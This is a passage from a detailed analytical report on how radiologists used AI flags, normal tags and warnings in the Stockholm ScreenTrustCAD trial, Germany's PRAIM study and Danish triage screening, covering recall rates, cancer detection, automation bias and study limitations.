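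Recalls fell only because the panel recalled a smaller share of the exams flagged by AI alone than of those flagged by the second radiologist alone. Replacing the second radiologist with AI removed 1,030 exams that only this radiologist had flagged and added 1,898 that only AI had flagged. The panel recalled 160 women (15.5%) from the radiologist-only group and 87 (4.6%) from the AI-only group. If it had recalled 15.5% of both groups, one radiologist plus AI would have led to about 1,760 recalls, 8% more than two radiologists instead of 4% fewer.

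A programme that replaces a reader with AI, as this hospital later did in routine screening, might not see the same fall. In the study, when only the AI flagged an exam, the panel knew that two colleagues had passed it. With a single human reader, only one colleague would have passed it, and the panel might take the flag more seriously. It could then find more cancers, but also recall more women. The study's comparison with two radiologists also differs slightly from ordinary practice, because the panel could see the AI's results for exams that only humans had flagged.

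### What the panel did with each kind of flag

In 2025, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues published a second analysis, *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, which divides the flagged exams by which reader had flagged them. It covers 54,991 women, slightly fewer than the first paper, and 235 cancers instead of 269. Both papers include all 19 cancers that only the AI flagged.

| Who flagged the exam | Exams flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found | PPV | Cancers found per 1,000 flagged exams |
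|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist alone | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 5 |
| AI alone | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 10 |
| Two radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 14 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% | 97 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34% | 283 |

The first two rows are the easiest to compare because in each, one reader out of three flagged the exam. Per 1,000 exams that one radiologist alone had flagged, the panel recalled 142 women and found about five cancers. Per 1,000 exams that the AI alone had flagged, it recalled 46 women and found ten. For the same number of exams, the AI's flags therefore led to a third as many recalls and twice as many cancers found. Even so, about 99% of the AI's lone flags led to no cancer diagnosis at that screening, so recalling all these women would have meant a great many unnecessary recalls.

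The figures in the 2023 paper imply that 11 of the 19 extra cancers were invasive, and that five were either invasive and larger than two centimetres or had already spread to the lymph nodes, so the extra cancers were not all harmless. Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* reports that when the researchers counted only invasive cancers, the PPV was 13% for cases flagged by the AI alone and about 3% for those flagged by a single radiologist. This gap is smaller than the one for all cancers, but still large.

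The other rows can be used to estimate how much each additional opinion mattered. Among exams flagged by one radiologist, the panel recalled 14% when the AI had not flagged them and 39% when it had. Among exams flagged by two radiologists, the shares were 57% and 83%. The panel recalled many more women when the AI agreed with a radiologist, which suggests that it did not ignore the AI. But a second radiologist's flag was associated with a larger rise, of 43 or 44 percentage points, compared with about 25 for the AI's.

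The number of cancers followed the opposite pattern. A second radiologist's flag roughly tripled the cancers found per 1,000 flagged exams, whether or not the AI had also flagged the exam. The AI's flag multiplied them by about 20. These ratios are approximate because a cancer counts only if the panel recalled the woman. But that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, especially since the panel recalled women more readily when two radiologists agreed than when the AI and one radiologist did.

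The evidence is firmer for exams the AI had not flagged, because the hospital examined every woman the panel recalled. Panels recalled 623 women whose exams had been flagged by one or both radiologists but not by the AI, and 18 of them had cancer. This group accounted for 46% of all recalls and 8% of the cancers found. In the other 605 cases, the panel overruled a negative AI reading that was correct, as far as further tests could show. That is under-reliance as the term is used here, although it was not necessarily unreasonable. Deferring to the AI on these exams would have missed the 18 cancers, and programmes differ on how many healthy women they are willing to recall to find one cancer. In this group it took about 35 recalls to find each cancer, compared with between three and four when the AI had flagged the exam.

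### Distrust or good filtering

Grimm (2025), a radiologist at Duke University, titled an editorial on the analysis *Radiologists Were Wrong to Mistrust the Machines*. Murphy wrote in a trade magazine article, *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling*, that radiologists were up to three times more likely to trust a human opinion than the AI's. Both descriptions go beyond the data, which show a threefold difference in how often panels recalled women. Trust is only one possible cause of that difference.

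According to AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, the researchers wrote that the results suggested "differential reliance" on the AI and on colleagues, which might lead a programme to underestimate what AI could contribute. They also acknowledged that the AI's flags might concern signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. In that case, a panel could consider every flag fairly and still recall few of the women the AI flagged.

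The high PPV of exams flagged only by the AI could mean that the panel distrusted the AI and demanded stronger evidence before recalling these women, but a panel that applied one standard to everyone could produce the same figures. Suppose a panel recalls every woman whose chance of cancer it puts above 2%, whoever flagged her exam. Of 1,000 exams flagged by only one radiologist, 140 might carry a chance of about 3% and the rest almost none. Of 1,000 flagged only by the AI, 45 might carry a chance of about 22% and the rest almost none. The panel would then recall 14% of the first group and 4.5% of the second, with PPVs of about 3% and 22%. These figures are very close to the Stockholm results.

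Now suppose that the AI's 1,000 flags also included 95 exams with a 3% chance of cancer, and that the panel dismissed them because no radiologist had flagged them. This panel does distrust the AI, since it would have recalled the same women on a radiologist's flag. Its recalls and PPV are the same as before, but about three more of the women it sent home per 1,000 flags have an undetected cancer. For the study's 1,886 exams, that would be five or six more missed cancers.

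The table cannot show whether the panel filtered the AI's flags well or distrusted them, because it does not report how many cancers there were among the 1,800 women whom the panel did not recall after the AI alone had flagged them. If hardly any of them had cancer, the panel filtered very well, finding nearly all of the cancers among the AI's flags while recalling fewer than one woman in 20. If 45 of them had cancer, the panel missed more than twice as many cancers as it found. Recalling all 1,800 would then have had a PPV of 2.5%, the same as the panel's recalls had when two radiologists had flagged an exam and the AI had not. The true number is probably between these extremes, and even a number much nearer the first would be compatible with some distrust.

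The flags that the panel accepted are not a reliable guide to the ones it dismissed. Dembrower and colleagues report that the AI's mark was in the right place for all 19 of the cancers that only the AI had flagged. But if a mark had been in the wrong place, the panel would have seen nothing suspicious there and would probably have dismissed the flag, as arbitrators sometimes did in the London experiment by Warren and colleagues. A cancer with a misplaced mark therefore had little chance of being among the 19.

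For exams that radiologists flagged and the AI passed, the results support the view that panels gave the AI's opinion rather little weight relative to how informative it was. For exams that only the AI flagged, the recall rate was low and the yield was good, but the results leave open whether panels should have recalled more.

### What the panel knew, and what the AI could show it

For every exam it judged, the panel could see the AI's overall score and, where the AI had found something specific, an outline of the area with its own score. The panel members also knew how their colleagues had read the exam. Before the study, the researchers held a workshop to explain the scores and marks. Karin Dembrower, first author on both papers and one of the hospital's 11 breast radiologists, also trained colleagues on the job.

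In the 2023 paper, Dembrower and colleagues suggest that panels were "nudged towards a negative decision" on the AI's lone flags by knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. This explanation differs from distrust of software. When only the AI had flagged an exam, two radiologists had passed it, whereas when only one radiologist had flagged it, one colleague and the AI had passed it. A panel that gave a human opinion more weight than the AI's would therefore be less inclined to recall the AI-flagged exam, both because the flag would count for less and because the opinions against recall would count for more. The study cannot separate these two effects because it had only two human readers, so both had passed every exam that the AI alone flagged.

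A radiologist who flags an exam can also explain the concern to the panel and answer questions about it. The radiologist might point to a cluster of calcium specks and say that it was not there two years ago, or that its shape is worrying. If the panel asks whether an old scar might account for it, the radiologist may defend the concern or drop it, and either answer helps the panel decide. Insight MMG supplied only a location and a number, so the panel had to work out what might be wrong there. If neither member could see a problem, nobody could argue for recall.

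The AI may also have lacked information that would give a radiologist reason to dismiss a flag. Dembrower and colleagues write that before a programme could let AI read alone, it would have to ensure that earlier mammograms and clinical information, such as current symptoms, were taken into account. The panel's discussion included the woman's medical history. A radiologist who found that the marked area had looked the same for years, or that the woman had had surgery there, would have had good reason to dismiss even a high-scoring flag.

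In this study, though, the radiologist who had flagged an exam often wasn't on the panel to argue the case. The hospital staffed its panels with whoever was available, whether or not they had read the exam before. If all 11 radiologists did equal shares of the work and were paired at random, a radiologist who alone had flagged an exam would have sat on its panel less than a fifth of the time. The rest of the time, the panel had to reconstruct that radiologist's reasoning, as it did the AI's. Panels still recalled women flagged only by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, so a colleague's ability to argue in person can hardly explain the whole gap.

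Part of the remaining gap may exist because a radiologist's flag meant that at least one person with the same training as the panel could see something wrong. This gave the panel reason to keep looking until it found the problem. The panel had no such assurance when only the AI had flagged the exam. On the same assumption of chance pairings, about a third of the panels for these exams would also have included someone who had already passed the exam and would have had to change their mind in front of a colleague.

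Other programmes arrange the consensus meeting differently. In the prospective study *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the meeting consists of two readers and the programme director, and the AI adds every exam to which it gives the maximum score of 10. If these are the same two readers who first assessed the exam, both have already rejected what the AI flagged, but the director has not yet assessed it. A programme's choice of arbitrators could affect what happens to an AI flag as much as the way the software displays it.

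One way to help the panel would be to tell it how often women with a given score have turned out to have cancer. AuntMinnie describes two of the cancers that only the AI flagged, which had very different scores. A 55-year-old woman with a score of 73 had a nine-millimetre invasive cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. A 49-year-old with a score of 54, barely above the threshold, had a six-millimetre invasive cancer that had not spread. A panel could weigh the cancer rate for such scores against its own view of the image. It might then recall a woman even if it could not see what the AI had marked, though it would have to explain to her why.

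### The missing follow-up

The researchers planned to follow the women for 23 months and look for interval cancers among those whom the panel had dismissed. Follow-up ended in May 2024 for the last women in the study. AuntMinnie reported in March 2025 that the analysis was still to come, and no results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

When the results arrive, the number of interval cancers among the 1,800 women will mean little by itself, because some women develop cancer after any negative screen. In MASAI's control arm, 1.76 per 1,000 did so within two years. At that rate, about three of the 1,800 would develop cancer even if the AI's flags were worthless. The most useful comparison would be with the 1,595 women whom the panel cleared after one radiologist alone had flagged them. A clearly higher rate among the women whose AI flags were dismissed would suggest that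 panels had applied a stricter standard to the AI. But a difference of perhaps five or six cancers could easily be due to chance.

The researchers would also need to check whether each cancer appeared where the AI had marked it, and whether a radiologist could have recognised it at the time. A 23-month follow-up may also be too short. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, more of the cancers with overruled AI flags were found at the next screening round than between rounds, so counting only interval cancers could make the panel look better than it was.

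A newer trial with a similar name, ScreenTrustMRI, tested whether an MRI scan helps women whose mammograms were negative but whom AI rated as being at high risk. It did not trace the women whose flags the panel had dismissed. Hall (2026) reports in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* that the rate of "early detection failure" among women who had the scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. The result suggests that a programme could offer a more sensitive test to some women whom AI flags when its radiologists see nothing to justify an ordinary recall, although a risk rating is not the same as a flag on a suspicious area.

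## Routine use in Germany with normal tags and a delayed warning

The software used in the German screening programme shows its warning to the radiologist who has just judged the exam normal, before anyone else is involved. If the radiologist accepts the warning, the exam goes forward with the radiologist's flag. In Stockholm, by contrast, an exam that only the AI had flagged went to a panel on which nobody could explain the flag. The German software also labels more than half of all exams as normal before anyone reads them.

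Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, evaluated this software in PRAIM, an observational study of 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each exam. This makes PRAIM a weaker test than MASAI of whether AI improves screening, but it can show what radiologists do with AI when they are free to ignore it, which a randomised trial usually cannot.

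### A tag before reading and a warning after it

In German screening, two radiologists read each exam independently. If either flags it, the exam goes to a consensus conference of at least the two readers and a head radiologist. Radiologists in PRAIM could read mammograms in their ordinary viewing software or in Vara MG, a viewer with built-in AI from the Berlin company Vara. The two readers chose separately, and each saw the AI's results only if they used Vara MG.

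The AI divides exams into three groups:

- About 60% have low scores and carry the tag "normal" in the worklist, so radiologists see the tag before they open the images. They can also open a separate list of tagged exams and read them one after another.
- About 1.5% have very high scores. The radiologist reads these exams without any AI marks. If the radiologist then calls the exam normal, the safety net responds with an alert and outlines the suspicious area. The radiologist has to reconsider and either accept the warning or reject it.
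- The rest have neither a tag nor a warning. The missing tag still tells the radiologist that the AI did not consider the exam clearly normal.

The tag could therefore affect how closely a radiologist looks, while the warning comes too late to influence the first reading. Eisemann and colleagues write that showing marks only after a normal judgement limits automation bias. That seems right for suspicious exams, but it does not apply to exams tagged normal. Radiologists could also become a little less careful if they expect the warning to catch any obvious cancer they miss, but PRAIM did not test this.

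The design originated in a simulation by Vara and two university hospitals, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), which used old German exams. The AI alone was less accurate than the average radiologist, but letting the AI decide the clearest cases and the radiologist decide the rest raised sensitivity by 2.6 percentage points and specificity by 1.0. The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every normal tag and every warning, whereas in PRAIM they rejected about half of the warnings they saw.

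### Detection and recall

Eisemann and colleagues counted an exam in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists submitted the report from the AI viewer. This group had 260,739 exams, and in 59% of them only one radiologist had used the AI viewer. The other 201,079 exams formed the control group.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% CI 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. The difference in recalls could be due to chance, but the study was designed only to rule out an increase of more than 10%, and it did.

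Most of the additional cancers were in situ. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be due to chance. Among invasive cancers, radiologists found more of the lowest grade and fewer of the highest. The increase therefore raises the same question of overdiagnosis as the one in MASAI. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that some in situ cancers would otherwise have become invasive before anyone found them.

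### Why radiologists switched viewers

During data collection, the researchers learned from feedback sessions that some radiologists used the AI viewer to read all the exams tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers had not planned for radiologists to choose the viewer according to the AI's result. The tag was visible in the worklist, so radiologists could sort the exams this way before opening any images.

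Eisemann and colleagues give two practical reasons for reading exams without a normal tag in a viewer other than the AI viewer. Radiologists at the consensus conference cannot easily display marks made in a different viewer from their own. Exams without the tag are more likely to reach the conference, so it was convenient to read them in the software that colleagues used. The AI viewer also lacked some functions that help with suspicious exams. For part of the study, it could not enlarge all four images at the same time, which other viewers typically could.

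These radiologists used the AI for the easy exams, then worked without it on the exams where it could have warned them. The control group contained 3,140 exams with scores high enough to activate the safety net, and no warning appeared for any of them. The reported reasons don't suggest that the radiologists distrusted the warnings. They apparently gave them up to get a better zoom function and an easier meeting, so the AI's actual position in the workflow may differ from the planned one.

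The switching also distorted the comparison. Of the exams tagged normal, 59% were in the AI group, compared with 53% of the others. The control group therefore had a larger share of the exams likely to show cancer, which made AI-supported reading look worse than it was. A small imbalance is enough to do this. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists used the AI viewer for 66.8% of tagged exams and 61.7% of untagged ones, the measured detection rates would differ by 13.6% even if the AI had no effect.

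To correct for this, the researchers estimated a propensity score for each exam, which is the probability that it would end up in the AI group given its tag and the combination of radiologists who read it. They then used overlap weighting, which counts each AI exam in proportion to its probability of having been a control exam, and each control exam in proportion to its probability of having been an AI exam.

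Suppose two radiologists together read 1,000 tagged and 1,000 untagged exams. The AI group contains 800 of the tagged exams and 500 of the untagged ones, and the rest are in the control group. Tagged exams then make up 62% of the AI group but only 29% of the control group. Overlap weighting counts each tagged exam as 0.2 of an exam in the AI group and 0.8 in the control group, so the tagged exams have a total weight of 160 in each group. Each untagged exam counts as 0.5, for a total of 250 in each group. Tagged exams now make up 39% of both groups, so a difference in detection can no longer come from one group having a larger share of them.

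The adjustment changed the results considerably.

| Measure | AI group, unadjusted | Control group, unadjusted | AI group, adjusted | Control group, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000 | 44.5 | 38.4 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Consensus conferences per 1,000 | 124.0 | 109.4 | 112.7 | 111.1 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 14.9% |

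Before adjustment, the AI group had 16% more recalls than the control group. The switching cannot explain this, because it gave the AI group more of the easy exams and should have lowered its recall rate. The likely explanation is that the radiologists who used the AI viewer most also recalled more women in general. The adjustment removes that difference by comparing exams read by the same combinations of radiologists. This is sensible, but the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on it.

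Weighting can only balance what the researchers recorded, and the tag is a coarse measure of how suspicious an exam looks. Untagged exams range from slightly unclear to obviously cancerous. A radiologist might open an untagged exam in the AI viewer, notice a mass and switch to the other viewer to enlarge it. If the other radiologist had not used the AI viewer either, the cancer would count for the control group, and the study would underestimate the benefit of AI. Radiologists who turned to the AI viewer when they were unsure could have made the study overestimate the benefit. The study has no record of what radiologists had seen before they chose a viewer.

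Eisemann and colleagues also adjusted for age, breast density, screening round and supervision by a third radiologist, and the gain in detection remained 17.6%. When they adjusted for individual radiologists instead of combinations, it was 19.0%. When they replaced the real AI with a placebo as a check, the estimated effect was close to zero, as it should be, but the uncertainty range was −9.9% to 11.6%. They conclude that their findings are "both unbiased and robust". "Robust" seems fair, at least for detection, but an observational study can't establish that its findings are unbiased, especially when the choice of viewer depended on the exam.

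The adjusted results also reflect only some of the radiologists. Of the 547 combinations of readers, 325 had exams in both groups. Combinations that always or never used the AI viewer have almost no weight, so the results barely reflect its most committed users. AI may also have influenced some control readings, since a radiologist who switched viewers after checking the worklist already knew which exams had no tag.

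### Reading times

In the AI group, the median reading time was 16 seconds for exams tagged normal, 30 seconds for exams with neither a tag nor a high score, and 99 seconds for safety-net exams. The means were much higher, at 39 seconds for tagged exams and 67 seconds for all others, presumably because a few readings were very long. For comparison, the Norwegian median without AI was 25 seconds.

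These figures are consistent with radiologists looking less closely at exams the AI has tagged as normal, but also with the tag having no effect. The AI tags the exams that look most clearly normal, and radiologists would probably read those faster anyway. Some of the time saved may also come from having tagged exams in a separate list, since reading them one after another is quicker than switching between easy and difficult exams.

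Reading times from the control group could have settled much of this, but the researchers had no technical means of measuring them. The AI had also scored the control exams and rated 107,164 of them as normal. If radiologists had needed 18 seconds to read these exams without AI, the tag would have made little difference, whereas 28 seconds would have meant that it shortened the reading considerably. Even with those times, the researchers would have had to account for the different viewers and how radiologists chose between them.

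The 99 seconds for safety-net exams include more than the time radiologists spent considering a warning. The AI's score defines this category, and in 44% of these exams no warning appeared because radiologists had already flagged them. Marking and describing a suspicious finding takes time. Where a warning did appear, the total includes the first reading as well as the second look. The published times do not show how long radiologists took to reject an alert after seeing it. Rejecting it after two seconds would be a very different kind of engagement from rejecting it after a minute with the earlier mammograms.

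### Warnings accepted and refused

The AI group contained 3,959 exams with scores high enough for the safety net. Radiologists initially called 2,233 of them normal and then saw the warning. They accepted it in 1,077 exams, or 48%. These led to 541 recalls, and 204 of the recalled women had cancer, a PPV of 38%.

In one case, neither radiologist had noticed a tissue distortion in the right breast. Both changed their assessment after seeing the warning, and the woman turned out to have an invasive cancer that measured nine millimetres before treatment.

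Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed all 204 cancers, but the true number is probably lower. An accepted warning means that one radiologist changed their assessment. In many exams the other radiologist was reading without AI and may already have flagged the cancer, which would have sent the exam to the consensus conference anyway. Even if they would have missed all 204, the warnings would have added 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group. That would not quite account for the whole adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, although the uncertainty around that gain is wide.

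When a radiologist had accepted a warning, the consensus conference recalled about half of the women, compared with 36% of all women whose exams went to a conference in the AI group. In Stockholm, panels recalled fewer than 5% of the women whom only the AI had flagged. The German and Stockholm rates are not directly comparable, because the German software warned about far fewer exams, a radiologist had already filtered the warnings, and in some cases the second radiologist had flagged the exam too. But the German arrangement may also have contributed to the higher rate. The radiologist who had accepted the warning took part in the conference and could point to what had changed their mind, while the Stockholm panels had no one to explain an AI flag in this way.

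Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 warnings, and nobody has reported how many of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues leave open whether the rejections spared women unnecessary recalls and overdiagnosis or missed chances to find cancer early. As in Stockholm, the cancer rate among accepted warnings (19% here) can't be used to estimate the rate among rejected ones. If 2% of the rejected warnings were for real cancers, radiologists missed about 23 cancers both before and after the warning. At 10%, they would have missed about 116, and the rejections would look much more like under-reliance.

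Another 536 women were not recalled even though a radiologist had accepted the warning. Following up only the rejected warnings would therefore leave out some women whose cancers the AI might have identified correctly.

### Normal tags followed and overruled

Radiologists also disagreed with some of the AI's normal tags. They sent 8,032 exams tagged normal to a consensus conference, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than three for accepted warnings. In one of the 20 cases, an invasive cancer, both radiologists used the AI viewer, saw a mass despite the tag and flagged the exam.

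For most of these recalls, the AI's tag was right as far as the further tests could show. Only 82 of the 1,905 women had a biopsy. Eisemann and colleagues write that the tag "may exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. The same bias would also make radiologists less likely to recall a woman whose cancer the AI had wrongly tagged as normal. The safety net offers no real protection against that mistake because it is designed for exams with very high scores.

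Because the AI also scored the control exams, the published counts allow a rough check.

| Exams rated normal by AI | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number of exams | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Women who had a biopsy | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers detected | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 100,000 exams | 13 | 23 |

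Radiologists in the AI group recalled more women overall than those in the control group, but the difference was smaller for exams tagged as normal. The unadjusted recall rate was 13% higher in the AI group for tagged exams and 31% higher for untagged exams. The tag may therefore have discouraged some recalls, although the warnings and knowing that an exam had no tag could also have widened the gap by increasing recalls among untagged exams.

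The cancer figures are more worrying. At the control group's rate, radiologists would have found about 36 cancers among the tagged exams in the AI group, but they found 20. The tag may have led them to pass some cancers they would otherwise have noticed. This explanation is plausible because radiologists often followed deliberately wrong AI ratings in a laboratory experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026).

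This is far from established, though, because with so few cancers the difference could be chance, and the counts are not adjusted for who read the exams. Switching could also have contributed, if a radiologist who noticed something in a tagged exam finished the reading in the other viewer. Even if the tag caused all 16 missing cancers, the warnings helped radiologists find many more. PRAIM did not test either function alone, so a programme could still reasonably ask whether it needs the tag to get the benefit of the warnings.

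### A scenario in which nobody reads the tagged exams

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled what would have happened if no radiologist had read the tagged exams in the AI group and all of them had counted as normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Recalls would have fallen by 15%, to 32.6 per 1,000, and consensus conferences by 19%. Detection would have hardly differed from that in the real AI group because only 20 of the group's 1,679 cancers were in tagged exams.

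The 56.7% reduction in reading workload reported for this scenario is the share of all exams that the AI tagged. The time saved would be smaller because radiologists already read these exams quickly. Based on mean reading times in the AI group, tagged exams account for about 43% of reading time. Fewer consensus conferences would save some more time.

The scenario assumes that radiologists would read the remaining exams exactly as they did in the study. In the AI group, about one exam in 155 led to a cancer diagnosis, but without the tagged exams it would have been one in 64. Radiologists who see cancer more than twice as often might search harder or recall more readily, and either would change the result. The estimate of 20 missed cancers also relies on what radiologists found while they could see the tag. If the tag made them less attentive, they would have found more cancers without it,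 and leaving these exams unread would miss more than 20. At the control group's rate, it would miss about 36, still only around 2% of the total.

German rules require two physicians to read each exam, so the scenario remains hypothetical there. But Vara received European certification for its AI as an independent second reader in October 2025, and for reporting clearly normal screening exams that no radiologist has read in September 2026. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that PRAIM, which the company cites in support, tested AI-supported double reading instead. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode immediately. Its monitoring system returns a site to full reading if detection, recall or other signals move outside set limits. One signal would become much weaker if nobody read the exams tagged normal. In PRAIM, radiologists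 reading these exams found 20 cancers the AI had missed, and without that reading, such cancers would be discovered only later.

### The company's role and the missing follow-up

Vara paid for PRAIM and helped design the study, collect and interpret the data, and write the paper. Eisemann and colleagues declare that three of the 14 authors were Vara employees with stock options, and that five others took part as radiologists and were customers of the company. Two researchers at the University of Lübeck did the statistical analysis, and two of the Vara employees reviewed it.

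This is a reason for caution, especially because the researchers had to replace their original analysis plan after discovering how radiologists chose the viewer. They explain the change openly, though, and chose the new method by testing several on simulated data. They also published the anonymised data and analysis code so other researchers can try different adjustments, which is a better safeguard than most company-funded studies offer.

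Vara also updated the software ten times and the underlying AI models three times during the study, so the results cover several versions. Eisemann and colleagues regard the study period as a learning phase and expect that radiologists may behave differently as they get used to the software. They could become better at recognising useful warnings, or quicker to dismiss warnings in general. Use has since spread. In Vara's own documents, its share of the German programme ranges from about 50% to more than 60%, according to The Next Web.

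Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow the women for two to three years to count interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening. The last women in the study had their mammograms in February 2023, so even the longest planned follow-up ended by February 2026. The University of Lübeck lists the project as completed in April 2025, with the 2025 paper as its only publication, and no interval-cancer results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Gommers and colleagues have already reported interval-cancer results for MASAI, which finished recruiting at about the same time.

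Researchers could also use the follow-up to compare the two groups' rates of interval cancer after exams that the AI rated as normal, with the same weighting as before. A higher rate in the AI group would be the clearest sign so far that the normal tag leads radiologists to miss cancers they could have seen.

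## Other European programmes

German radiologists in PRAIM read some exams with AI and others without it over the same months, so the exams read without AI serve as a rough control group. The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, switched its whole screening programme to AI on 18 November 2021, so researchers can only compare screening after the switch with screening before it, when several other conditions also differed. Studies of programmes in Germany, Hungary and Spain have tested other positions for AI, and recalls rose in most of them.

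### Triage in the Danish capital

The region offers screening to about 220,000 women aged 50 to 69, and its radiologists read the exams from five clinics at one site. Before the switch, two radiologists independently read each exam. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 60,751 women screened in the 13 months before the switch with 58,246 screened in the 11 months after it.

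The region uses Transpara, the same product as MASAI. If an exam has a low score, the AI counts as the first reader and one of 19 senior radiologists is the second. If that radiologist disagrees with the AI and flags the exam, it goes to consensus. Two radiologists then discuss it or bring in a third, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital*. Exams with higher scores go to two radiologists, who read independently and can see the AI's marks. The AI cannot recall anyone by itself, however high the score.

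In MASAI, a radiologist who found a low-scoring exam suspicious could recall the woman without asking anyone. In Denmark, the radiologist needs a colleague's agreement to do this, so a low-scoring exam gets a second human opinion when the first reader disagrees with the AI.

The region had considered giving the AI more authority. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026), the head of the programme describes an earlier simulation on 114,421 exams in which AI cleared the exams with the lowest scores and recalled the women with the very highest. False positives fell by 25%, and sensitivity fell from 70.8% to 69.7%. The region nevertheless kept a human reader for every exam.

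| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| PPV | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Invasive cancers as a share of those detected | 84.9% | 79.6% |
| Median screening interval | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists also did 33.5% fewer readings. In Vejborg's figures, which run to the end of 2022, radiologists reading alone examined 53,438 low-scoring exams, recalled 215 women and found 14 cancers, or one in about 3,800 exams. All 14 were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists had earlier images to compare with, but the AI did not. This suggests that comparing a low-scoring exam with older ones may be the most useful thing a single reader can do. A reader who skims is probably more likely to skip that comparison. The figures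 do not include any cancers the readers missed.

### How much of the Danish change came from AI

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes at about the same time. Readers may be more experienced in one period than in the other, a clinic may have bought new machines, or more time may have passed since the women's last screening. In Denmark, the recall rate and the screening interval are both reasons for caution.

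The recall rate fell by 20%, but it had been unusually high beforehand. Vejborg gives a rate of 2.5% for the previous screening round, from July 2018 to September 2020. Compared with that round, recalls under AI hardly fell. The programme's earlier priority for women with a history of breast cancer can't explain the drop, because they made up almost the same share of women before and after the switch (4.6% and 4.7%).

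The choice of baseline also affects the estimate of time saved. Vejborg equates the work of assessing one recalled woman with 30 to 50 single readings. If AI lowered the recall rate from 3.09%, it prevented about 370 recalls in the study period, equivalent to 11,000 to 18,000 readings on top of the 39,000 saved directly. If the proper baseline is 2.5%, it prevented about 26 recalls, equivalent to roughly 1,000 readings.

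At first, only exams with scores up to 5 went to a single reader. The region raised the limit to 7 on 3 May 2022, and the recall rate fell from 2.72% before the change to 2.29% after it. One reader generally flags fewer women than two, so sending more exams to single reading should lower recalls, though other things may have changed over the year.

The main problem with the cancer detection result is the longer interval between screenings. Danish women in this age group develop roughly four breast cancers per 1,000 a year, judging by the cancers found at screening and in the two years after it. Five extra months could add as many as 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women, more than the measured increase of 1.2. The actual number must be smaller, because some of these cancers would cause symptoms before the next screening.

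Vejborg compares detection rates among women with similar screening intervals. Among those screened between 2.33 and 2.66 years after their previous exam, radiologists found 9.6 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.4 without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But most women in the AI period had waited longer than 2.66 years, and most in the earlier period had waited less than 2.33. For intervals above 2.66 years, the rates were 7.7 with AI and 6.6 without it, but so few women had waited that long before AI was introduced that the uncertainty range for the rate without it runs from 0.8 to 12.5. AI probably raised detection, but it is hard to say by how much.

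*AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*, from the Radiological Society of North America, quotes an editorial by the radiologists Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald. They warned that the minimum follow-up of 180 days was too short to assess missed cancers. They also noted the larger share of in situ cancers and cautioned that higher detection might not lead to fewer interval cancers.

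Later results partly answer the first concern. Lauritzen and others extended the comparison to 270,974 women, 156,151 of them screened with AI. With AI, sensitivity rose from 69.7% to 73.3%, so interval cancers fell from 30.3% to 26.7% of all cancers found at screening or within two years. Detection rose from 6.5 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. If all these figures refer to the same women, there were about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 both with and without AI. Screening found more cancers, but apparently no fewer appeared afterwards, as Lee and Friedewald had warned might happen.

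The region has also upgraded Transpara, from version 1.7 at the start to version 2.1 now. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 of what appears to be the same product. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. An upgrade like this could change which exams get two readers even if the programme keeps the same threshold.

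### AI as a third reader in Hungary and Germany

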